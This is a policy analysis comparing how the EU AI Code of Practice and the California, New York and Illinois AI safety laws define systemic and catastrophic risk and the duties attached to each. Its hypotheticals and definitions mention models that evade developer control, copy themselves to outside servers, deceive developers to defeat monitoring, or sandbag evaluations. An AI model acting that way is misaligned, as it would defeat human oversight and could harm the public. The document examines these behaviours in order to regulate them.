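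Critics called the second list "optional", which is roughly right. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), developers had to consider the other risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, but had to select them for further assessment only if they were "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the models. A developer could therefore examine discrimination briefly and conclude that less advanced models also discriminate, without assessing it further.

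### The legal argument for a short list

The case for narrowing starts from the Act's requirement that providers assess systemic risks. Article 3(65) limits these to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and Article 3(64) defines those capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. A harm that ordinary models cause just as readily is therefore not a systemic risk, however serious. For example, large-scale discrimination by a hiring tool may be unlawful and may hurt many people, but a company could cause it with a much weaker model.

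The chairs still held this view when they finished the Code. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call a risk's specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition of systemic risk. Because they read the Act as a law about frontier AI, they kept the list of risks short and expected the duties to fall on only a few companies.

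CDT replied that discrimination meets even this strict test, citing research in which larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones but also showed more prejudice against its speakers. This finding undermines the assumption that bias fades as models improve, but it is weaker support for the claim that discrimination is *specific* to advanced capabilities, because the smaller models showed prejudice too.

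By contrast, the industry paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the chairs to remove harmful manipulation from the required list. The paper is in the German parliament's lobby register and names no author. It argued that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities and depends heavily on how a company builds a model into a product, and that Article 5 of the Act already bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques.

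The paper's case for a shorter list creates a difficulty for the chairs. If existing bans and the importance of context were reasons to drop discrimination, they were also reasons to drop manipulation. The chairs could answer that advanced models may be unusually persuasive, as the second draft's wording implied, but that is an empirical claim that the text of Article 3(65) can't settle.

### The negotiators' letter

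On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft, eight people who had negotiated the Act published a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. They included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council, where national governments sit. The others were current and former members of parliament from the centre-right, liberal, social democratic and green groups. The eight objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", and said they had never intended this.

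The negotiators' main argument was that the chairs had taken the Act's capability test for designating models and wrongly applied it to risks. Under the Act, a model can qualify for extra duties because of its capabilities or because of its size and reach. Its provider must then assess any systemic risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights and society.

They compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On their reading, once the authorities have designated a model, its risks are inherently significant and don't need to be narrowed further by severity. This directly challenged the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in which signatories commit to selecting risks that are "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation".

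The argument is strongest for models that qualify because they are widely used. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 fell below the compute threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it for other reasons, such as its number of users. Researchers had found problems with bias, harmful content and disinformation in R1. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argue that DeepSeek would not have to address any of these problems if it signed the Code. This is slightly overstated, because a large disinformation campaign could count as harmful manipulation. But it would be odd for regulators to designate a model because it has many users and then exclude the risks that come from wide use.

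The letter is weaker on the wording of Article 3(65). The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is in the definition of a systemic *risk*, so the chairs did not have to take it from the rules for designating models. The negotiators quote the article's list of protected interests but do not explain what this phrase adds. It may only identify the kind of model the risk must come from, in which case any large-scale harm from such a model would qualify. The chairs' reading gives the phrase more effect, but the negotiators' reading fits better with recital 110 and with the designation of models by reach.

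The negotiators' recollection of what they meant does not settle the matter, because they wrote a year after Parliament had voted on the Act and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. They also made a constitutional argument, citing case law that requires legislators to decide the essential rules rather than delegate them. The chairs could reply that a voluntary code does not change the Act. According to the preamble to the third draft, gaps in the Code do not release providers from their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But that duty covers discrimination only if discrimination is a systemic risk, which was the point in dispute.

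### The chairs' other reasons

The chairs also gave another reason besides the definition. In the third draft, as quoted by CDT, they accepted that the demoted risks were serious but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They pointed to the Act's own rules for AI systems (the products built on models) and to EU laws on data protection, online platforms and dominant digital companies.

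CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each:

- The Act's rules for AI systems may not apply, because a product can use a frontier model without being high-risk. Where they do apply, the product's maker has to address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information, and it may have no way to change the underlying model.
- Under data protection law, regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and so outside the law.
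- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model developer would have to run such a service as well.
- The Digital Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeepers" and does not require any assessment of fundamental rights.

CDT makes a good case that other laws would miss some of the harm. This is a reason against the chairs' choice as policy, but it matters less to the legal question, because a gap in other laws does not by itself make a risk systemic under Article 3(65).

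A third reason appears in an explainer that the chairs published with the draft. More than a dozen organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, responded in a joint letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning*. The letter quotes the explainer as aiming to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". This is the chairs' most direct acknowledgement that they built on company practice. But the quoted words are about the framework approach as a whole, and don't establish that the chairs took the four risks from company practice.

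The signatories objected that company frameworks were a poor guide to the Act. The explainer cited nine frameworks, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By the signatories' account, only one made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. If the chairs wanted the Code to resemble these frameworks, they would have had little reason to keep discrimination on the list.

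The letter's signatories also answered the argument that rights risks arise mainly in finished products. They pointed out that choices made in training and fine-tuning a model affect these risks, and that the Act gives model providers a particular responsibility because so many products depend on their models. The industry paper, by contrast, argued that the required list should include only risks that a developer can assess in the model itself. It accepted, though, that child sexual abuse material is one kind of unsuitable content that providers can identify in training data with more legal clarity. Model developers are therefore well placed to control part of at least one of the demoted risks.

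### Who influenced the change

Critics suspected commercial pressure. The civil society letter expresses a fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues saw the process "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They also describe a workshop where one participant, whom workshop rules prevented them from naming, spoke of reducing requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

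This evidence is weak. The industry paper responds to the third draft, so it can't have caused the changes in that draft. Nor does it ask for the removal of discrimination, which had already happened. It shows that providers, or someone arguing their case, still found the list too long. The paper argues that unnecessary requirements would use up "finite" resources for managing risk. CDT had also cited limited capacity, but in support of the opposite priorities.

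The objectors had ties to one another. CDT Europe, where Lazaro Cabrera works, signed the civil society letter, and Harris signed it in his own name. Caroli had worked for Benifei for ten years. Their agreement is better evidence of a coordinated campaign than of several experts separately reaching the same reading of the Act. Others complained independently, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which thought the draft was moving away from the Act's protection of fundamental rights.

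Several objectors also argued that the short list departed from international practice, which Article 56 requires the drafters to take into account. The G7 code covers bias and privacy, as does the *International AI Safety Report*, whose editor, Yoshua Bengio, chaired one of the Code's drafting groups. This shows that the chairs knew about these harms and that experts took them seriously, but not that the harms meet the Act's definition, because neither document applies the condition about high-impact capabilities.

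### What the final text conceded

The final Code gave the objectors part of what they wanted. Appendix 1.1 opens with the five broad types of risk, which the chairs took from the second condition of Article 3(65). In March these were headings in a list for "potential consideration", but the July version requires every signatory to start from them when looking for further systemic risks. The final examples also include concentration of power, which is not in the optional list that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote from the third draft.

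The chairs kept the four specified risks from March in Appendix 1.4. They did not return discrimination to the required list or make automated AI research a separate category again. They also did not accept the negotiators' central argument, and a developer may still drop discrimination from its assessment if it concludes that the danger is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the Code's recitals, readers should resolve doubts about the appendix by considering the probability and severity of the harm and the definition in Article 3(65), which contains the disputed words.

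In their closing statement, the chairs asked the Commission to go further and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The negotiators had urged Virkkunen to reject any Code that failed to reflect their reading of the Act, but the Commission published this one. Harmful manipulation stayed on the required list, so industry did not get everything it asked for either.

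## How American statutes define catastrophe

California's definitions of catastrophe require both a minimum amount of harm and that an AI model brought it about in one of the ways listed. A developer can therefore set aside a cyber risk at the outset if the likely damage is only $300 million. The EU Code does not allow this, because it sets no numerical threshold for harm in its four specified risks.

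California's legislature defined catastrophe twice, as "critical harm" in SB 1047 and a year later as "catastrophic risk" in SB 53. The SB 53 definition is broader in some respects, especially on weapons and loss of control. But it omits cyberattacks that people direct with a model's help, which SB 1047 covered when the target was critical infrastructure. It also has no general clause for unlisted grave harms.

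### Critical harm in SB 1047

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the vetoed bill, lists four critical harms. Each counts only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, "caused or materially enabled" it:

- Someone creates or uses a CBRN weapon and causes mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and a model either conducts the attacks or provides "precise instructions" for them.
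- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. The crime must be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
- Other "grave harms to public safety and security" occur that are comparably severe.

The bill defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state, but it doesn't define "mass casualties". The weapons item requires mass casualties and sets no alternative threshold for damage in dollars, so a radiological device that contaminated a port without killing anyone would have qualified only under the last item.

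That last item is a catch-all that sets a level of severity but does not specify what the model must have done. A developer therefore could not have ignored a danger just because the drafters hadn't thought of it, but would have had to guess which unlisted harms a court would consider comparable.

An earlier version of the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, pointed out that if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its developer might escape the law because a person could just as easily have used a knife. Senator Wiener and the bill's sponsors explained that they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the test with a specific exclusion for public information.

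The committee called its own solution imperfect, partly because information on the internet might have come from another advanced AI model. The drafters later limited the exclusion to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. They also excluded harms from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to what the software could do.

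### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to a large harm. The harm counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

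- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- engages in conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries count together and must total more than 50, so an incident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 21 would meet the threshold. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The dollar threshold is twice SB 1047's and, unlike SB 1047's, is not adjusted for inflation.

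SB 53's definition is broader than SB 1047's in several ways. A contaminated port now counts as a weapons harm if the damage exceeds $1 billion. A cyberattack can be on any target, not just critical infrastructure. Evasion of control is a separate item, as in President Biden's 2023 executive order, whereas SB 1047 mentioned only autonomous conduct that would be criminal. But SB 53 requires a minimum level of harm, which the executive order did not.

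SB 53 defines autonomous crime more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have covered crimes a model committed with limited human oversight, while SB 53 covers only those committed with no meaningful oversight. SB 53 also lists the crimes that count, and the list does not include manslaughter or arson. If an unsupervised model burned down $2 billion of property without hurting anyone, SB 1047 would have covered it, but SB 53 would do so only if the model had also evaded someone's control.

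Naming murder creates a further difficulty because murder depends on the killer's state of mind. The June 2024 wording of SB 1047 addressed this by referring to a hypothetical human "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 has no such phrase, so a developer or court has to decide what the hypothetical human would have known and intended.

SB 53 keeps the exclusion for public information but requires that the information be available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Under SB 1047, the developer of a large model could have argued that a chatbot too small for the bill to cover already gave the same answer. SB 53 rules out that argument, but is less clear about what happens if someone posts the smaller chatbot's answer on a website. SB 53 also adds an exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military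 use of a model.

SB 53 defines a *risk*, so a developer has to consider what could happen in the future. An accident that kills 40 people is below the law's threshold, but it may show that the same model could foreseeably kill more than 50 next time, and that possibility would be a catastrophic risk. The threshold is therefore clearer when applied to past events than to the dangers a developer should be assessing.

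### How the definition narrowed

An earlier version of SB 53, written after SB 1047, still covered assistance with cyberattacks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July 2025. That version called the listed items "dangerous capabilities" and defined them separately from catastrophic risk.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 amendments | SB 1047, AGORA's copy | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
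|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm floor | Mass casualties; $500 million except for CBRN | Mass casualties; $500 million except for CBRN | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model causes or enables | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Any attack that a model conducts or assists | Any attack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight |
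| Related events | A single incident or several related ones, for cyberattacks | A "series of cyberattacks" | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Other crimes by a model | Serious or violent felonies, autonomously | Crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited oversight | Extortion, theft, or serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful oversight |
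| Evasion of control as a separate item | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Catch-all | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The July committee amendments to California's SB 53 widened the bill by halving the casualty threshold to 50. They kept assistance with cyberattacks and the words "scheme, or course of conduct", but the final version included neither. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists Assembly amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September.

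The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), says in general terms that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Among the changes it mentions is the merging of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. In July, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes were separate items, and only the crimes had a condition about human involvement. The drafters combined the two, so a stricter version of the condition now applies to cyberattacks as well. The analysis doesn't explain whether this was a deliberate concession or a side effect of tidying up the text.

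Neither Wiener nor Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, mentioned cyberattacks when describing the changes at the hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Wiener said that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the governor's administration. Billen also attributed the final amendments to negotiations with the administration and stakeholders.

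The committee cited a principle for choosing risks from the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto. The group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. As an example, the committee said that a large cyberattack once needed a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can write the malware and find weaknesses on its own.

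That principle can't explain the change, because the committee used the same example in July to justify the broader wording. If anything, a model that writes malware for an unskilled attacker is a good reason to cover assistance. The legislature's findings in SB 53 also mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" and malicious uses, without limiting either to unsupervised models.

When a committee member asked about the worst scenarios, Wiener's examples included models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid". SB 1047 could have covered a model that helped a person do this. The final wording of SB 53 would cover the model only if it carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Wiener also mentioned models that encourage children to kill themselves, but said this might or might not fit the bill's definitions. A single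 death is clearly below the bill's minimum level of harm.

A reasonable argument for leaving out assistance is that security researchers ask models for much of the same help that attackers do. In their 2023 texts, the White House and the G7 acknowledged that cyber capabilities are also useful for defence. But neither committee analysis of SB 53 gives this as the reason for the change.

The catch-all was already missing from the July version, so the September negotiations did not remove it. The veto message, as the committee quotes it, criticised SB 1047 for focusing on large, expensive models and for lacking an empirical basis, but did not object to the catch-all. The demand for evidence may have encouraged the drafters to name specific dangers, since it is hard to show evidence for a harm that nobody has identified. But SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable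 risk of critical harm, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Vague wording is less dangerous for a company in a disclosure law, so the change in duties made a catch-all easier to defend.

In September, industry groups still opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. In the letter that the committee reproduces, they objected to the revenue threshold, the treatment of companies that modify models, the protection of trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but not to the list of conduct. The earlier amendments may have satisfied them on that point, or they may never have cared much about it.

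### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 has a second definition for events that developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and it reaches some harms far below the catastrophe floor. AGORA's copy gives four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
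- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The items on stolen weights and loss of control require only one injury, which doesn't have to be serious. The item on deception requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Unexpected deception of the developer during some other test could still count.

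This definition also became narrower over the summer. The version in the Assembly committee's July analysis covered unauthorized access to a model's weights that hurt no one, loss of control that damaged only property, and deception that did not demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk. The enacted law excludes all three. It also omits a fifth kind of incident that the committee proposed adding, in which a model reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time.

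The clearest loss from SB 1047 is its coverage of stolen model weights. A foreign intelligence service or criminal group that stole a frontier model could remove its safeguards and use it later, but under California law the theft is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. SB 1047's broader term, "artificial intelligence safety incident", covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

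SB 53's incident reporting rules are also stricter for accidents than for misuse. If a developer loses control of a model and it injures one person, the developer must report it. But if a criminal uses the same model to kill 40 people while keeping control of it, the developer doesn't have to report the deaths unless they result from tampering with or stealing the weights. The rules will therefore produce more information about small failures of control than about small attacks.

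### Four cases

The following hypothetical cases show when an event, or the danger of it, meets the definitions.

In one hypothetical case, criminals use a chatbot to shut down a large hospital network, and 60 patients die. The criminals choose the target and supervise the attack, and the chatbot gives them detailed instructions. SB 1047 would probably cover this, because a large hospital network is likely to be critical infrastructure, the chatbot provided precise instructions, and most people would call 60 deaths mass casualties. If the chatbot had written the attack code instead of explaining the steps, a developer could dispute whether code is an "instruction", but the catch-all would still apply.

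SB 53 does not cover the attack, although 60 deaths is above the law's threshold. The item on cyberattacks and crimes doesn't apply because the attackers were supervising the model. If the criminals had tricked the model into ignoring its safety training, a lawyer might argue that it evaded its developer's control, but this is a weak argument because the criminals did the evading. The law might cover the attack if they had given an AI agent a goal and left it to work alone for a week, but SB 53 does not say how much supervision is "meaningful".

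In a hypothetical case, a model working without supervision attacks three water systems in a week. Each attack kills 40 people but causes no serious injuries and little property damage. SB 1047 would cover this as a series of cyberattacks with 120 deaths in total. Under SB 53, each attack falls below the threshold. California's attorney general could argue that the three attacks were a single incident because one model carried out one plan. But the legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered this case, and a court could infer that legislators did not want separate events added together. The single-incident requirement also excludes harms that build up slowly.

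The deaths could still be reportable. If the developer had lost control of the model, a single death would be enough to make the event a critical safety incident. If a user had told the model to attack and then left it alone, it's less clear that anyone lost control.

Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and runs there for several days before its developer finds it, but does no harm. The escape isn't a critical harm under SB 1047, but it would probably be a safety incident under that bill if it increased the risk of one. Under SB 53, the escape itself does not meet the harm floor, but it could be strong evidence of a catastrophic risk, because evasion of control is one of the listed kinds of conduct and the model might do more harm next time. The developer must report the escape as a critical safety incident if the model hid its actions to defeat the developer's monitoring and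 this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not if the model got out through a badly configured server without deceiving anyone.

**Weapons help from public sources.** A model combines details from dozens of published papers into a workable guide to making a pathogen and helps the user fix mistakes. The user releases the pathogen and kills 200 people. The developer's best defence under SB 1047 is the exclusion for publicly available information, because an ordinary person could have found each paper. The result is uncertain because the exclusion does not specify whether the information must be available in one place, although the help with the user's own mistakes was presumably not public.

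SB 53 is stricter on the developer here. Scattered papers are not "substantially similar" in form to a complete guide, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. SB 53 also requires the assistance to be at expert level, which seems likely on these facts. If the model had only repeated a guide already on a public website, both definitions would exclude the resulting harm.

| Case | Critical harm under SB 1047? | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
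|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack that people direct, 60 deaths | Probably | No, because people supervised the model | No |
| Three related attacks by an unsupervised model, 40 deaths each | Yes | Probably not, unless they count as a single incident | Yes, if the developer lost control |
| Escape without damage | No, but probably a safety incident | Not as a harm, but possibly evidence of a risk | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
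| Weapons guide from scattered public sources, 200 deaths | Uncertain | Probably | Probably, because the risk materialised |

SB 53 covers the weapons case more clearly than SB 1047 and lists loss of control as a danger, so it is not simply a weaker version of the earlier bill. Its main omissions concern cyberattacks and harms spread over several events.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. California's Assembly committee already thought the two bills defined risks and incidents similarly. The 2026 amendment brought them much closer by replacing the earlier article of New York's business law with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's text. The new definition keeps California's single-incident rule and its condition about human oversight, and it has no catch-all.

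New York also borrowed California's reasons for the law. At the end of SB 53's findings, California's legislature states that it wants more transparency, "but" that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. New York's finding is the same except that it replaces "but" with "and". Both states also require the same four things in an incident report. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists New York's requirements as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

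Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives New York's threshold as "50 or more people", while California's is more than 50. This wording is probably a loose summary rather than evidence of a lower threshold, since New York's definition otherwise copies California's closely.

The New York and California laws differ mostly outside the definition of catastrophe. The New York State Senate's outline of its act includes a section on rulemaking authority, whereas California's legislature dropped a plan to let the attorney general redefine by regulation which developers the law covers. MultiState reports that New York kept several provisions from its original bill. These differences could change how New York administers its law, but they do not add to the ways a catastrophe can arise under the definition.

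The Senate version of Illinois's SB 315 also keeps the same list of risks, with the same harm threshold, single-incident rule and three kinds of conduct. Illinois added an outside audit of what developers do about the listed risks, but the audit doesn't require them to consider others.

Based on the wording alone, the four cases should have the same outcome in all three states. But each state's courts interpret its own statutes, and the shared text doesn't settle what counts as "meaningful" oversight or a "single incident". The case of the three water attacks could be harder to predict outside California, because the best evidence against adding the deaths together is that California's legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from its bill, and a court in New York or Illinois might give that history less weight.

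## What a developer must do once a risk is listed

For each risk on its required list, the Code gives a developer a long series of tasks to complete before releasing a model. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk, but leaves most of the plan's content to the developer. Both instruments list CBRN risks, but the Code offers concentration of power only as an example, and SB 53 omits it.

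### CBRN risk under the Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the work into identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. A developer about to release a model more capable than any it has sold, for example, would go through these three steps.

Measure 2.1(2) makes every specified systemic risk, including CBRN, an identified risk, whatever the developer thinks of its own model. Under Measure 2.2, the developer then writes scenarios for the risk. For CBRN, one might describe a few people with some laboratory training using the model to produce a toxin. The developer chooses the number of scenarios and their level of detail, but both must be appropriate to the risk.

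The second stage has five parts, which can overlap:

- **Background information (Measure 3.1).** The developer gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, for example from scientific literature, past incidents or interviews with experts.
- **Model evaluations (Measure 3.2).** It tests what the model can do and tends to do, using methods that are at least state of the art.
- **Risk modelling (Measure 3.3).** It works out the pathways by which the model could contribute to an attack or accident, building on the scenarios.
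- **Risk estimation (Measure 3.4).** It estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number, but a label such as "moderate" is also allowed.
- **Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5).** It keeps collecting evidence about the model in use, and gives independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with few safeguards.

The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. A developer therefore can't defend a weak biology test by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. However, one recital accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, which would help a developer whose model plainly knows little chemistry or biology.

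Appendix 3 sets the standard for the evaluations. Testers must try as hard to get dangerous help from the model as the attackers in the scenario would. If those attackers could retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests, the testers must be able to do the same. They must also use methods that reduce the chance of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The appendix is unusually specific about the resources testers need. They need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, which they can show with, for example, a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method of their own, or three years' work in the field. They need enough computing power for long tests and repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. They also need time to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code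 gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and methods.

The developer must also bring in qualified evaluators from outside the company, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Roughly, this means it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and presents no materially different risk scenario, so a company's new flagship would rarely qualify. The earlier model can be one that was on sale before the Code existed, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The second exception is for a developer that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds no suitable evaluator. It may then go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

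That decision is the third stage. Measure 4.1 requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers for CBRN based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer might set one tier at helping a trained chemist save time and a higher one at guiding a beginner through every step. In its safety framework, the developer must describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached. Because there is always a higher tier to watch for, the work continues after a model passes its tests.

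If the developer finds the risk unacceptable after allowing a safety margin, Measure 4.2 bars it from proceeding until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. If it finds the risk acceptable, it must justify this in a report to the AI Office. The report must include all the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report every six months.

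The Code does not set a limit on acceptable risk. The developer sets the risk tiers and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so it could follow every step properly and still choose a lenient threshold. But it would have to defend that threshold to the AI Office.

### Concentration of power under the Code

A developer must check whether concentration of power meets the Act's three conditions for a systemic risk, which Appendix 1.2 repeats, but it doesn't have to do this for CBRN. When the developer lists the risks to check in this way, it must take account of incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office or the EU's scientific panel.

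Suppose the developer considers whether a head of government could use its model to replace the officials whose cooperation he or she would otherwise need. This risk arguably meets the first condition, because only a very capable model could do the officials' work. It could also meet the second, a significant impact on the EU market, if the government were European. The third condition, that the impact can spread at scale through the value chain, is easier to dispute, because a leader who uses the model inside one government does not obviously cause harm that spreads through the businesses that build on the model. The developer could decide on this ground alone that the risk is not systemic.

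The same difficulty arises when one group builds one chemical weapon with a chatbot's help. A developer could answer that every product using the model has the dangerous capability, so the potential for harm spreads even if each attack is local. But a developer that accepted this answer for CBRN would have trouble rejecting it for concentration of power. The Code doesn't require developers to apply the test to CBRN, so they never have to make the comparison.

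Once the developer concludes that concentration of power fails the test, Measures 2.2 to 4.1 no longer apply to that risk, so the developer need not write scenarios, run evaluations or set tiers for it. Measure 7.3(1)(a) requires the developer to describe its risk identification process in its report to the AI Office, but does not expressly require a reason for each risk it rejected. The office could still ask for those reasons, since Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and to provide that information on request. The public might learn much less, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

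### Where the two sets of duties differ

If the developer instead concludes that concentration of power is a systemic risk, it takes on nearly all the duties that apply to CBRN. The Code applies the scenarios, evaluations, modelling, estimates and external testing to "each identified systemic risk", whether the developer identified it or the chairs specified it.

Under the formal exception in Measure 4.1(1)(b), a developer may use other criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable if tiers do not suit that risk. For example, a developer might reasonably say that no single level of capability marks the point where a model helps someone seize power, and instead set rules on who may use the model and for what purpose. It can't do this for any of the four specified risks, even though manipulation may be just as hard to divide into measurable levels. A developer that uses other criteria for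 a risk also doesn't have to forecast future capabilities for it, because that duty applies only to risks that have tiers.

The Code's duties are also likely to require the most work where a field of testing already exists, even when their wording is identical across risks. A "state-of-the-art" evaluation of biological risk has to match an existing body of tests, but the same phrase requires less where few tests exist. External evaluators must know the risk and have experience of testing models for it. A developer that advertised for specialists in concentration of power might find none, and could then use the exception for unsuccessful searches.

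| | CBRN under the Code | Concentration of power, if the developer finds it systemic | Concentration of power, if the developer does not | CBRN weapons under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | Developer considers it and applies the three conditions | Developer considers it and applies the three conditions | In the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Scenarios, evaluations, modelling and estimates | Required | Required | Not required | Developer describes and follows its own approach |
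| Test of acceptability | Measurable tiers, with at least one not yet reached | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable | None | Developer's own thresholds |
| Forecast of future capability | Required | Required only if the developer uses tiers | Not required | Not required |
| External evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Required, with two exceptions | Not required | Developer describes how it uses them |
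| Reporting | Full results to the AI Office | Full results to the AI Office | Description of the identification process | Published summary of assessments and results |

### What SB 53 requires

California deliberately took a lighter approach. Senator Scott Wiener drew on a "trust, but verify" principle from the governor's working group when he expanded his bill, SB 53, in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic supported the law partly for this reason. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the company's view that SB 53 applies the principle through disclosure, without prescribing technical requirements.

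In the enacted text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches a set list of subjects. These include its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of using its own models internally. For CBRN weapons, the developer would have to explain how it would recognise a model capable of expert-level help. The law does not require a particular kind of test, a minimum number of days of testing or any outside evaluator.

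A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

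These duties make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to a six-week biology study before each major release, skipping the study breaks the law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less. The developer can also revise its framework later, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The Code makes it harder to promise less, because signatories must keep their frameworks at least state of the art.

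One advantage of SB 53 is that the public can read a large developer's framework and the summaries of its assessments, although the company may redact trade secrets and security information. Under the Code, the AI Office gets much fuller information, but outsiders may see only a shortened version.

### Penalties and enforcement powers

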